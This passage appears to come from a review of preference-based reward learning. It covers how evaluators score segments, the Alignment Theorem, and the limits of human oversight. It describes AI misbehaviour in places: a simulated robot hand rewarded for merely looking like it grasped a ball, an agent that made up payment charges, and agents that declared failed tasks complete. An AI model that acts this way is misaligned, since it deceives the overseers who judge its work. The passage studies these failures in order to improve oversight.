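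Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, comes closer to the robot case, using data from 876 occasions on which 120 people interrupted and corrected a robot arm as it moved objects. Wang compared two accounts of how people valued the robot's behaviour before they stepped in. In one, the value falls steadily until the person intervenes. In the other, inspired by the peak-end rule, the value rises to a peak and then drops. Since nobody can observe these values, Wang trained a model based on each account and tested how well it could infer the robot's intended goal and predict when the person would intervene.

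The steady decline did better on both tests. In the runs Wang used to choose between versions of the models, it predicted the time left before an intervention with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the peak and drop. Its error in inferring the goal was also lower (0.16 against 0.24 on a measure of the distance between probability distributions), although the margins of error overlapped slightly.

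The steady-decline account is based on the idea that people monitor behaviour continuously and step in once enough deviations have accumulated, which resembles adding. But the model requires only that each moment be worse than the last, and people who reacted only to the present moment could produce the same pattern. The peak in Wang's model is also a high point on the way to a failure, whereas the peak in the colonoscopy studies was the worst pain. And people who interrupt a robot decide while watching, so their corrections are little evidence of how they would rate the same behaviour from memory.

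## What are people comparing when they choose between two stretches of behaviour?

The task continues after a segment ends, so an evaluator who last sees the courier one street from the goal can tell that the delivery is almost done. Partial return, the usual score for a segment, leaves this out because it adds up only the rewards within the segment. Researchers have proposed other scores that account for where the segment leads or how good the agent's decisions were.

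### Four ways to score a segment

Suppose a segment runs from state s₀ to state sₙ, with rewards r₀ to rₙ₋₁. V*(s) is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from there on, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Without discounting, the four main candidates are:

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ | The rewards inside the segment |
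| Regret | Sum of V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) over all steps | How far the actions fall short of the best ones |
| Change in expected return | Partial return + V*(sₙ) − V*(s₀) | How much the total the agent can expect has risen or fallen |
| Bootstrapped return | Partial return + V(sₙ) | The rewards so far plus what the evaluator expects to follow |

The V in the last row has no star because it stands for the evaluator's own expectation, which may be wrong and need not be based on optimal behaviour. Regret is the only one of the four measures for which lower values are better.

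The next table shows these scores for the courier, who loses 1 per move and gets 10 for delivering. The calculations assume that the evaluator's expectations are correct and that the courier acts optimally after the clip.

| Two moves that take the courier | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 5 moves away to 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
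| from 5 moves away to 7 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| from 9 moves away to 7 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| from 2 moves away to 4 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

All four segments have a partial return of −2, so an evaluator who goes by partial return is equally likely to choose any of them. But for segments that start five moves from the goal, moving towards it twice has a regret of 0 and moving away from it twice has a regret of 4. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, an evaluator who goes by regret picks the segment that moves towards the goal with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. Change in expected return and bootstrapped return also differ by 4 between these two segments, so they give the same probability.

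Regret and bootstrapped return can disagree when the segments start in different places. One courier goes from nine moves away from the goal to seven, making no mistakes. Another goes from two moves away to four, making two mistakes but still ending closer to the goal. An evaluator who judges by regret chooses the first courier 98% of the time, while one who judges by bootstrapped return chooses the second 95% of the time.

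Knox and colleagues give an example in which partial return seems clearly wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In another, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The scrape has a negative reward and the coming crash lies outside the clip, so the first car has the higher partial return.

### Judging decisions and judging outcomes

A bad decision can turn out well when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a 1% chance of winning 100, and the task ends after the draw. Buying a ticket loses 1 on average, so the best action is not to buy.

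| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket and win | 98 | 98 | 1 |
| Don't buy a ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a ticket and lose | −2 | −2 | 1 |

An evaluator who judges outcomes ranks buying the winning ticket first, not buying second, and buying the losing ticket last. If the evaluator judges decisions instead, not buying ranks first and the two purchases tie for last, because the buyer made the same mistake both times.

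Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they do. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out that the two kinds of judgement carry different information. Judgements of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, while judgements of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

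Partial return and change in expected return are the same in the lottery, but they can differ. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a delivery game with tunnels that lead to random places. Suppose there is a one-way tunnel like this three moves from the courier's goal. Entering it takes one move, and the courier comes out either one move or nine moves from the goal, with equal probability. The state three moves from the goal has a value of 7. The average of 9 and 1 is 5, so entering the tunnel is worth −1 + 5 = 4, and its regret is 7 − 4 = 3.

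| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk one move towards the goal | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the tunnel and come out near the goal | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| Take the tunnel and come out far away | −1 | −7 | 3 |

Walking and the lucky trip through the tunnel have the same partial return, but the tunnel trip has a higher change in expected return and walking has lower regret. The change in expected return averages −3 over the two tunnel exits, which equals the negated regret. In general, change in expected return equals negated regret plus the effect of luck.

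### When the scores agree

If the result of every action is certain, Q*(s, a) is simply the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. The regret of a step is then V*(sₜ) − rₜ − V*(sₜ₊₁). When we add these up over a segment, all the values in between cancel:

Regret = V*(s₀) − (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁) − V*(sₙ)

This is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, so without chance the two scores always predict the same choices.

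If both segments also start in the same state, V*(s₀) cancels out of the comparison, leaving the partial return plus the value of the last state. This sum is the bootstrapped return of an evaluator with correct expectations. If both segments also end the task, their last states have zero value, and all four scores predict the same choices. If outcomes depend on chance but both segments start in the same state and end the task, only regret can differ from the other scores, as in the lottery ticket example.

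Researchers can avoid the disagreement between summed rewards and change in expected return by using comparisons of full trajectories instead of short clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates full-trajectory comparisons for this reason, and argues that summed rewards on short segments don't match human judgements. But longer trajectories make learning harder, because the learner has to work out which of many more steps made one trajectory better.

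The choice of score also matters little for chatbots trained on single replies, because both replies follow the same prompt and end the task. But it matters a lot in chess or football, where reward comes only with a win or a goal. Nearly every short clip of a chess game has a partial return of zero, even one in which a player loses the queen.

### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret against people's choices in a simple game. A van moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and either ends the game. A move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin on a cell adds $1, and a roadblock subtracts $1.

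The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read the rules and drove the van on practice maps. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, usually three moves long, and could choose either segment, call them equal, or say they couldn't tell. Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a quiz about the game and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 gave 1,812 usable preferences.

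The researchers knew the game's reward function, so they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret and check which predicted people's choices better. They measured this by cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the answer a person chose. They counted an answer of "equal" as half a choice for each segment. For partial return and regret separately, they fitted the reliability β on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth. They did this ten times, so that every answer was in a test set once.

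| Prediction | Test loss |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.69 |
| Logistic rule with partial return | 0.62 |
| Logistic rule with regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.62 corresponds to a typical probability of 54% for the recorded answer, and a loss of 0.57 to about 56%. Regret was better, but neither score predicted individual answers well. Part of the loss was unavoidable, since no model can have a loss below 0.69 on an answer of "equal". The researchers also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this didn't improve the predictions.

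The researchers also tested more directly whether the values of the first and last states affected choices when the difference in partial return was held constant. They looked separately at pairs in which the first segment's partial return was lower by exactly 1 and by exactly 2, the only groups with enough suitable data. In both groups, people tended to choose the segment whose state value had risen more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is stronger evidence against partial return than the difference in losses, because it doesn't depend on regret being the right alternative.

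### How much weight the start and the end get

Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible score in which the start value, the partial return and the end value each have their own weight. The table shows the best-fitting weights next to those implied by the other scores, all scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1.

| Score | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
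| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return with correct values | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret (negated) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The flexible score had a test loss of 0.55, slightly better than regret's. People gave the end of a segment nearly as much weight as the rewards inside it. But they gave the start only about half the weight that regret gives it, which puts them midway between regret and bootstrapped return.

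This makes sense if people find it easier to see where the van ended up than to remember how good its position was at the start. If the fitted weights carried over to the courier, evaluators would choose the move from nine to seven over the move from two to four only 57% of the time. Regret predicts they would do so 98% of the time, and bootstrapped return predicts 5%.

### What the learned reward functions led to

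Predicting choices is useful mainly if it leads to better behaviour, so Knox and colleagues also hid the game's reward function and tried to recover it from the preferences. They learned one reward function assuming partial return and another assuming regret, computed the best policy for each, and scored the policies with the true rewards. They counted a policy as near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from the score for random driving to the best possible score.

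Learning with regret takes more computation because the value of every state changes whenever the learner adjusts the rewards. To avoid solving the whole game each time, the researchers prepared policies for 70 other reward functions in advance and used them to estimate the values.

They split the preferences into training sets of different sizes. With about 180 preferences or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret assumption nearly always gave somewhat better average results. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often. When the researchers applied the learned rewards to 100 new maps, the regret assumption did better at some training set sizes and about equally well at the others.

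The largest difference came from a first round of 1,437 preferences, where regret led to almost perfect driving and partial return led to driving worse than random. This difference isn't evidence about how people choose, because the first round lacked pairs in which one segment ended the game earlier than the other. Without such pairs, partial return can't determine whether an ordinary move should have a positive or a negative reward. Adding them in a second round fixed most of the problem.

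The flexible score predicted people's choices best, but it did not lead to better driving than regret did at any training size. Predicting choices slightly better therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward function.

### How far the evidence goes

The experiment used one grid, and the result of every move was certain. Regret and change in expected return were therefore identical, so the data can't show whether people were judging the van's decisions or its outcomes. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs that partial return and regret rank differently, which makes the test more informative, but the losses would differ for randomly chosen clips.

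The experiment is also limited because the researchers told participants what everything was worth, which they had to do to calculate the scores. In ordinary reward learning, nobody knows the evaluator's reward function, so choices alone can't rule out partial return. If an evaluator compares segments by regret, we can describe exactly the same choices as partial return by giving each step a reward equal to its advantage. A courier's move towards the goal would then have a reward of 0 and a move away a reward of −2. The experiment shows that people don't add up the dollars they were told about, but some other set of step rewards could still fit their choices.

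Regret also assumes that evaluators can recognise the best action. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best move from most cells would be hard to work out. Participants probably couldn't calculate regret exactly, yet it still predicted their choices better, which counts in its favour. A rough sense of whether the van was making progress was enough for them, but it may not be enough in a task where sensible moves look like mistakes to a beginner.

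A later study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues supports the finding. In a second grid game, about a spaceship, the choices of people trained in neither score matched regret more closely than the choices of people trained to use partial return matched partial return. However, each group had only ten people, and some of the researchers had also worked on the original study.

More complex tasks also provide indirect evidence. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) note in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that the reward functions Christiano and colleagues learned tended to anticipate later rewards. We would expect this if evaluators chose clips partly for what would happen next and the learner treated all of their approval as reward.

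### Evaluators who don't know the best action

An evaluator can have expectations about the future without knowing the best policy. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes that evaluators extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching. The proposed score adds the rewards in the segment to an estimate of what the same agent will earn afterwards, and allows for a limited error in that estimate.

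This can change how much position matters. If the courier makes a wrong move one time in three, it needs three moves on average to get one cell closer, so a cell d moves from the goal is worth about 10 − 3d instead of 10 − d. A clip that takes it from five moves away to three then scores −2 + 1 = −1, and one that takes it from five to seven scores −2 − 11 = −13. The difference is 12, compared with 4 for a courier that will act optimally after the clip. An evaluator who expects the courier to make wrong moves should therefore care more about how close it is to the goal.

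Marklund and Van Roy go further and allow the evaluator to be wrong about how the world works. In their main example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. It can take one step left, to the edge of the grid, or two steps right, towards the treasure. Most people would choose the steps to the right. But someone who believes the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would choose the step to the left.

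To see how large the effect can be, suppose the grid is a row of nine cells, with the robot in cell 2 and the treasure in cell 9. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward, and reaching the treasure adds 10.

| Segment | Partial return | Bootstrapped return if the evaluator knows the row ends | Bootstrapped return if the evaluator thinks it wraps around |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step left, to cell 1 | −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 9 = 8 |
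| Two steps right, to cell 4 | −2 | −2 + 5 = 3 | −2 + 6 = 4 |

Although both evaluators want the same thing, the one who knows that the row ends chooses the steps to the right 88% of the time, while the one who thinks it wraps around chooses the step to the left 98% of the time. Under partial return, either evaluator would have a 73% chance of choosing the step to the left, because partial return doesn't depend on their beliefs.

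Suppose a robot knows that the row ends and tries to learn from the mistaken evaluator. If it assumes that the evaluator judges by regret and knows how the grid works, it can explain the choice only by concluding that something on the left is valuable. If it assumes that the evaluator judges by bootstrapped return, it can instead conclude that the evaluator expects good things to follow from cell 1.

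The robot needs comparisons for which these explanations predict different preferences. A reward counts every time the robot earns it, but an expectation counts only at the end of the segment. Suppose one segment goes from cell 2 to cell 1 and back, and another goes from cell 2 to cell 3 and back. Both incur a penalty of 2 and end in cell 2, so the mistaken evaluator is indifferent. If cell 1 itself contained something valuable, the evaluator would prefer the first segment.

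Similarly, an evaluator who keeps choosing chess clips in which the opponent loses the queen may care only about winning. If the learner assumes that the evaluator compares clips by bootstrapped return, it can attribute these choices to the evaluator's belief that capturing the queen helps to win, instead of learning to capture queens for their own sake.

### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation of goals from beliefs works under two axioms. The axioms connect preferences over lotteries between infinite trajectories, which represent what the person ultimately wants, to preferences over segments, which represent what an evaluator tells the learner.

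Under the first axiom, reward representation, a reward function expresses what the person wants. Of two lotteries, the person prefers the one with the higher expected return as the discount factor approaches 1. In effect, they prefer the lottery with the higher average reward per step, and if the averages are equal, the one with the larger total advantage along the way.

Under the second axiom, alignment, the person imagines that the future after a segment follows a fixed policy for the agent and a fixed rule for how the world responds, both of which may be wrong. The person prefers segment A to segment B exactly when they would prefer A followed by its imagined future to B followed by its imagined future. In the long run, the share of time spent in each state of the imagined future must not depend on which segment came first.

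The Alignment Theorem then has two parts:

- Some reward function r and value function V exist such that the person ranks segments by bootstrapped return.
- For any r and V that reproduce the ranking of segments, r also reproduces the person's preferences between lotteries.

The second part makes the theorem useful because a learner that finds any r and V matching the person's choices can discard V, which contains the person's beliefs, and train the agent on r.

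To prove the first part, we start with the average reward per step that the person imagines in the long run. The imagined future eventually stops depending on where it started, so this average is the same after every segment. We subtract it from every reward, which doesn't change the ranking of infinite trajectories because they all lose the same amount per step. The adjusted rewards add up to a finite total, which we can split into the sum inside the segment and the sum expected afterwards. The sum expected afterwards depends only on the segment's last state, so it is the V we need.

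For the second part, we must show that two reward functions that fit the same choices can differ only in their zero point and unit. We compare segments that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Both reward functions must have the same best step and the same worst step, and we can rescale them so that these steps have rewards of 1 and 0. Suppose they assign different rewards to some other step, say 0.6 and 0.4. We then compare a segment that repeats this step 1,000 times with a segment that contains the best step 500 times and the worst step 500 times. The first segment totals 600 under one reward function and 400 under the other, while the second segment totals 500 under both. The two functions predict opposite choices, so they can't both fit.

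This argument uses long segments the way von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries. A segment that spends half its time on the best step replaces a 50% chance of the best outcome. Evaluators therefore don't have to compare lotteries, and in principle learning doesn't require knowing how often they make mistakes, as long as they choose the better segment more than half the time.

People who judge by partial return also fit the model, since they act as if V were zero everywhere. Setting V to zero everywhere normally conflicts with the second axiom, which requires the values a person imagines to be consistent with the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy resolve this by adding a fictitious state with no rewards, and the person imagines that the agent goes there as soon as the segment ends.

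### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that the future eventually stop depending on its starting point, which rules out some ordinary beliefs. Suppose an evaluator expects a vase to stay broken if the robot breaks it and to stay whole otherwise. The theorem doesn't cover this evaluator, because the segment then has a permanent effect on which states the future contains.

The proof also requires the person to rank any sequence of steps, even impossible ones such as the courier moving from one street to the next 1,000 times in a row without going back in between. If the person compares only realistic clips, more reward functions may be consistent with their choices.

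The zero point also matters, because it can change which behaviour is best in a task that ends, as with the dog at the door. To apply the theorem to the courier, we would have to treat "parcel delivered" as a state the courier never leaves, and learn the reward for staying there along with the other rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy point out that they assume the evaluator's rewards depend on states the learner can observe. They also assume that beliefs stay fixed, whereas real evaluators learn from what they watch. Someone who sees a robot drop two cups will probably expect it to drop more, even if the table is clean when the clip ends. Since V depends only on the last state, it can't represent this change in expectations unless the state records that the cups were dropped.

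### Two simulated evaluators with the same goal

Marklund and Van Roy simulated two evaluators on a 5 × 5 grid to test whether an algorithm could separate goals from beliefs. Both evaluators wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One believed that walls would stop the robot, while the other believed that it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The second evaluator therefore also valued the other corners highly.

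The two evaluators each chose between short random segments using the logistic rule with bootstrapped return. The learner had no information about either evaluator's beliefs. It fitted a reward and a value for every cell by maximum likelihood and recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices.

With segments that always ended in different cells, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. The grid had only 25 cells, but this is more than eight times the number of preferences Knox and colleagues collected. Giving the evaluator's expectations more weight relative to the rewards slowed learning. Comparing segments that ended in the same cell sped it up, because the expectations then cancelled out.

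The support for using bootstrapped return to separate goals from beliefs therefore consists of a proof and a simulation in which the evaluators followed the model exactly. The delivery game provides some mixed evidence about real people. The large weight on the end value fits bootstrapped return well, but the weight of −0.53 on the start value doesn't, because bootstrapped return ignores how good the agent's position was at the start. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that adding a term for the starting state to their model could account for this. That term would cancel whenever both segments start in the same state, so a designer who controls which segments people see can also avoid the issue.

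## How do length, attention and missing information limit what evaluators can judge?

The scores in the previous section are all based on the assumption that the evaluator knows what happened in a segment. But a clip may end before a mistake has consequences, a recording may be too long for anyone to check, and a camera may miss the part that matters.

### How much to show

Short segments make it easy to tell which step the evaluator liked. If two clips of the courier start in the same cell and differ only in the last move, that move must explain the choice, but if two trajectories differ in 60 moves, one choice shows only which trajectory the evaluator prefers overall.

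However, short segments hide the consequences of mistakes. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs of AI agents that operate a computer. In one run, the agent skipped seven payment records at step 14 and made up the charges instead. The invented figures appeared in a saved memo and, 50 steps later, in a draft post. A clip from the middle of that run would have shown an agent making normal progress. Over four-fifths of the failures began with an error of perception or planning, or with stopping at the wrong time. Such mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the last step.

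In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that very short clips saved little time, because people first had to work out what was going on. For longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in line with the length, so the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true. Comparing longer clips was more useful than comparing single frames, but less useful per frame. These findings come from Atari games and simple simulated robots, where a second or two can show a lot.

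*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories so that summed rewards are a reasonable stand-in for human judgement, except in an insulin-dosing task, where a full run lasts 5,760 steps. Short segments would have required calculating regret, which took too much computation in its tasks, such as setting pandemic restrictions and controlling traffic. The paper suggests that the difficulty of assigning credit may explain some of the noise in its results.

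This is a good argument for simulating comparisons of whole trajectories, but it doesn't show that people can make them, because nobody compared two 192-step pandemic trajectories and decided which government did better.

### Whether a run failed, and where

Some evidence on how well people judge long recordings comes from research on AI agents. Hu and colleagues had ten graduate students label their agents' runs. For each run, a student read the instruction, the actions and the screenshots, then marked each item on a checklist as passed or failed. For three of the six agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs. The two students agreed on whether the agent had completed the task in 89.2% to 98.6% of those runs, depending on the agent.

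Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values here were still high after this correction for chance, between 0.77 and 0.88. The agent with 98.6% agreement had a κ of 0.86, which implies chance agreement of about 90%. Chance agreement was this high because the agent completed only about 5% of its tasks, and two students who each answered "failed" for a random 95% of runs would agree about 90% of the time.

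People agree much less about where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer science students to find the cause of failure in runs averaging 156 steps. The students had to name the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired, and the part of the system responsible. They practised on 100 runs first, and an annotation typically took 30 to 40 minutes. Two or three students independently annotated each of 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of answers.

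| Distance between the two chosen steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

When the students disagreed, therefore, they usually chose steps that were not close together. When both students blamed the same part of the system, they chose the same step 59% of the time. When they blamed different parts, their steps were a median of 42 apart, which suggests that they had picked different mistakes.

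One run shows why this is hard. An agent planning a trip on a $1,200 budget read a nightly room price of $317 as the price for two nights. Later checks approved the plan, including one that corrected a different sum but missed the room price. With flights at $596 and the room at $634, the trip cost $1,230 before meals. The final label is step 73, where the agent first misread a price this way, although the apartment it chose appears at step 74. Without the rule about the earliest error, an annotator could reasonably have blamed the failed checks.

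The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Two people guessing would often agree on a yes-or-no question, but hardly ever on one step out of 150. Hu and colleagues' students had a checklist, while those in the other project had to work out what caused a failure. The samples also differ: one contains successes and failures at desktop tasks, and the other contains only failures, in areas such as programming and travel planning. A fair test would ask the same people both questions about the same runs.

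Some of the disagreement may also come from the question evaluators are asked. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model marked the step where the error first entered in 88 failed runs. People had already marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The AI's step was the same in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. When it was earlier, this was usually because a plan already contained a wrong assumption that the later step acted on. The study had no second set of human labels to check the AI's work against, but both answers can be right. An evaluator who has to penalise "the mistake" must decide whether to penalise the plan or the action.

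A designer can ask evaluators to judge the whole run, which they do fairly consistently, but their judgment doesn't locate the error. If the designer asks them to identify the faulty step instead, two evaluators will often penalize different steps.

### Confident supervisors

Evaluators may miss something even when they largely agree on a verdict. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent on six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the built-in checks fail, and a comment in the code pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read, edit and test the code and question the agent before handing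 it in.

Each participant was given two of the silent-defect tasks, and 71 attempts had usable results. Participants fixed the defect in 28 attempts and missed it in 43. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for fixed ones.

Few of the misses came from not checking at all.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
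|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two further tasks, participants fixed the defect in another way. One task was to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

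Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the beginners were not correspondingly less confident.

Attention also seemed to depend on what had just happened. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades after a success. Overall, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Practice may explain part of that improvement.

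The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and one participant said the stakes felt low. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall miss rate would differ with other defects. Still, professional developers describe similar habits. Several of those interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip an agent's reasoning or give up on it because reading it takes too much time or attention. The developers in Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* (2026) did little monitoring while the agent worked and mostly reviewed the result.

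Although the participants were supervising an agent rather than labelling data, 43 defective programs would enter the training data as good ones if a developer treated their acceptance as approval. Discarding answers with a confidence below 4 would remove only nine of them. A better warning sign was how thoroughly people thought they had checked, compared with their own usual level. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

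### When the evaluator can't see what happened

Even a careful evaluator can go wrong if the recording is misleading. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching the video thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. They gave positive feedback, so the learner was rewarded for placing the hand in front of the ball.

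To see how this misleads a learner, suppose that a grasp is worth 10 to the evaluator and each movement costs 1.

| Clip | What happened | What the evaluator believes | Evaluator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Grasp, 5 movements | Grasp, 5 movements | 5 | 5 |
| B | No grasp, 2 movements | Grasp, 2 movements | 8 | −2 |

A learner that treats the scores as accurate ranks stopping in front of the ball above grasping it. In a comparison, the logistic rule with β = 1 gives clip B a 95% chance of being preferred. An agent trained on these answers gets better at looking successful from the camera's position.

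Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believes. They describe behaviour by its features, which here are "grasp" and "number of movements":

True value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its worth)

Evaluator's score = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its worth)

An ordinary reward function is the special case in which each kind of step is a feature, and the feature's amount is the discounted number of times that step occurs. The method doesn't require this, so it also covers people whose preferences don't fit a sum of step rewards.

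If the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, it can use even a mistaken judgement to recover what the evaluator wants, by solving for the value of each feature. If a grasp is worth g and a movement is worth m, clip A gives g + 5m = 5 and clip B gives g + 2m = 8, so m = −1 and g = 10. Clip B really contained no grasp and two movements, so the learner can calculate its correct score as 0 − 2 = −2.

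This doesn't always work. If both clips had two movements, the learner would have only one equation, g + 2m = 8. A grasp could be worth 10 and a movement −1, or the evaluator could be indifferent to grasping and value each movement at 4. In the second case, clip B would be as good as a real grasp. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when adding and subtracting multiples of the evaluator's beliefs about the clips can produce every mix of features that can occur. This is possible in the original example. Subtracting clip B's beliefs from clip A's leaves three movements and no grasp, with a score of 5 − 8 = −3, so two movements without a grasp are worth −2.

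A wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs can do more harm than no model. Suppose the evaluator notices that the hand has missed the ball and gives clip B a score of −2, but the learner still assumes that the evaluator was fooled. Its equations are g + 5m = 5 and g + 2m = −2. The solution is m = 2.3 and g = −6.7, so the learner infers that the evaluator dislikes grasping.

Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly. In 2024, Lang and other researchers treated a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of states, and showed in small theoretical examples that modelling it can help. Lang and Forré think it unrealistic that people form such probabilities, so they used features instead. They also prove that the learner can replace the true model with a broader one if the broader model can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and leaves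 no ambiguity. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

The same mathematics applies when the evaluator sees everything but can't interpret it, as with a long proof or a program with a silent bug. Bootstrapped return instead concerns the evaluator's beliefs about what will happen after the segment, and a learner may need to model both.

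### Which errors are random?

Evaluators sometimes press the wrong key or look away for a moment. If these lapses are equally likely whichever option is better, they cause random errors, which don't reverse a preference but can distort its size. Suppose one answer in ten is a coin flip and the learner doesn't allow for this. A true gap of 2 between two options then looks like 1.7, and a gap of 10 looks like only 2.9, because evaluators choose even an obviously better option no more than 95% of the time. The second gap is five times as large as the first but looks less than twice as large. Including the coin flips in the feedback model, as Christiano and colleagues did, corrects this if the assumed rate is right.

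Inattention causes systematic errors when some things are easier to miss than others. People miss silent defects more often than visible ones, so they favour behaviour that fails silently. Length can have a similar effect. For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people independently judged each of about a thousand computer-use runs, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Failed runs were markedly longer than successful ones, and longer runs are harder to verify. An evaluator who tires and accepts whatever looks finished will therefore approve failures more often than reject successes. Sun and colleagues found this bias in the 27 AI models they tested as judges, which often accepted a failed run because the agent had declared the task complete.

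Missing information also causes systematic errors. Everyone who watches the robot hand from the same angle has the same blind spot, so a camera at a different angle would help correct these errors, but more evaluators or more clips from the same camera would not.

Choosing the wrong length can cause both systematic bias and imprecision. If a clip ends before the damage appears, evaluators will consistently favour careless behaviour unless they anticipate what comes next. Verdicts on whole trajectories can be right, but the learner still needs many of them to work out which actions deserve credit. More data can fix this imprecision.

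### Simulated evaluators

Human answers are expensive, so researchers often test their methods on programs that compare segments using a known reward function. B-Pref, a benchmark Lee and colleagues published in 2021, includes simulated evaluators with human-like flaws. A short-sighted evaluator gives more weight to the last steps of a segment. A mistaken one gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, and a skipping one doesn't answer if neither segment is good enough.

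Suppose the short-sighted evaluator multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step before the end. One clip has rewards of −4, −1 and −1, and another has −1, −1 and −4. Both add up to −6, but the evaluator scores them at −5.1 and −5.7 and prefers the one with the early mistake 64% of the time. This resembles people's preference for improving sequences, although the evaluator is adding up weighted rewards and gives no special weight to the worst moment.

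In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) train simulated robots for many users with different tastes, starting the training for one user from a robot already trained for another. They tested this method with perfect simulated evaluators and with ones that had B-Pref's flaws, all comparing 25-step segments. With 12 users, the flaws reduced average satisfaction from 0.51 to 0.39 in one of the four tasks. In the other three, satisfaction was slightly higher with the flaws, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

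This is evidence that the method tolerates flaws of this type, but the flaws in this section are harder to deal with. The mistaken evaluator is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a difficult one, whereas the people supervising the coding agent caught some defects nine times as often as others. All three evaluators know the true reward of every step they see, so none can mistake a near miss for a grasp. They also score only the steps inside the segment and ignore where the segment leads.

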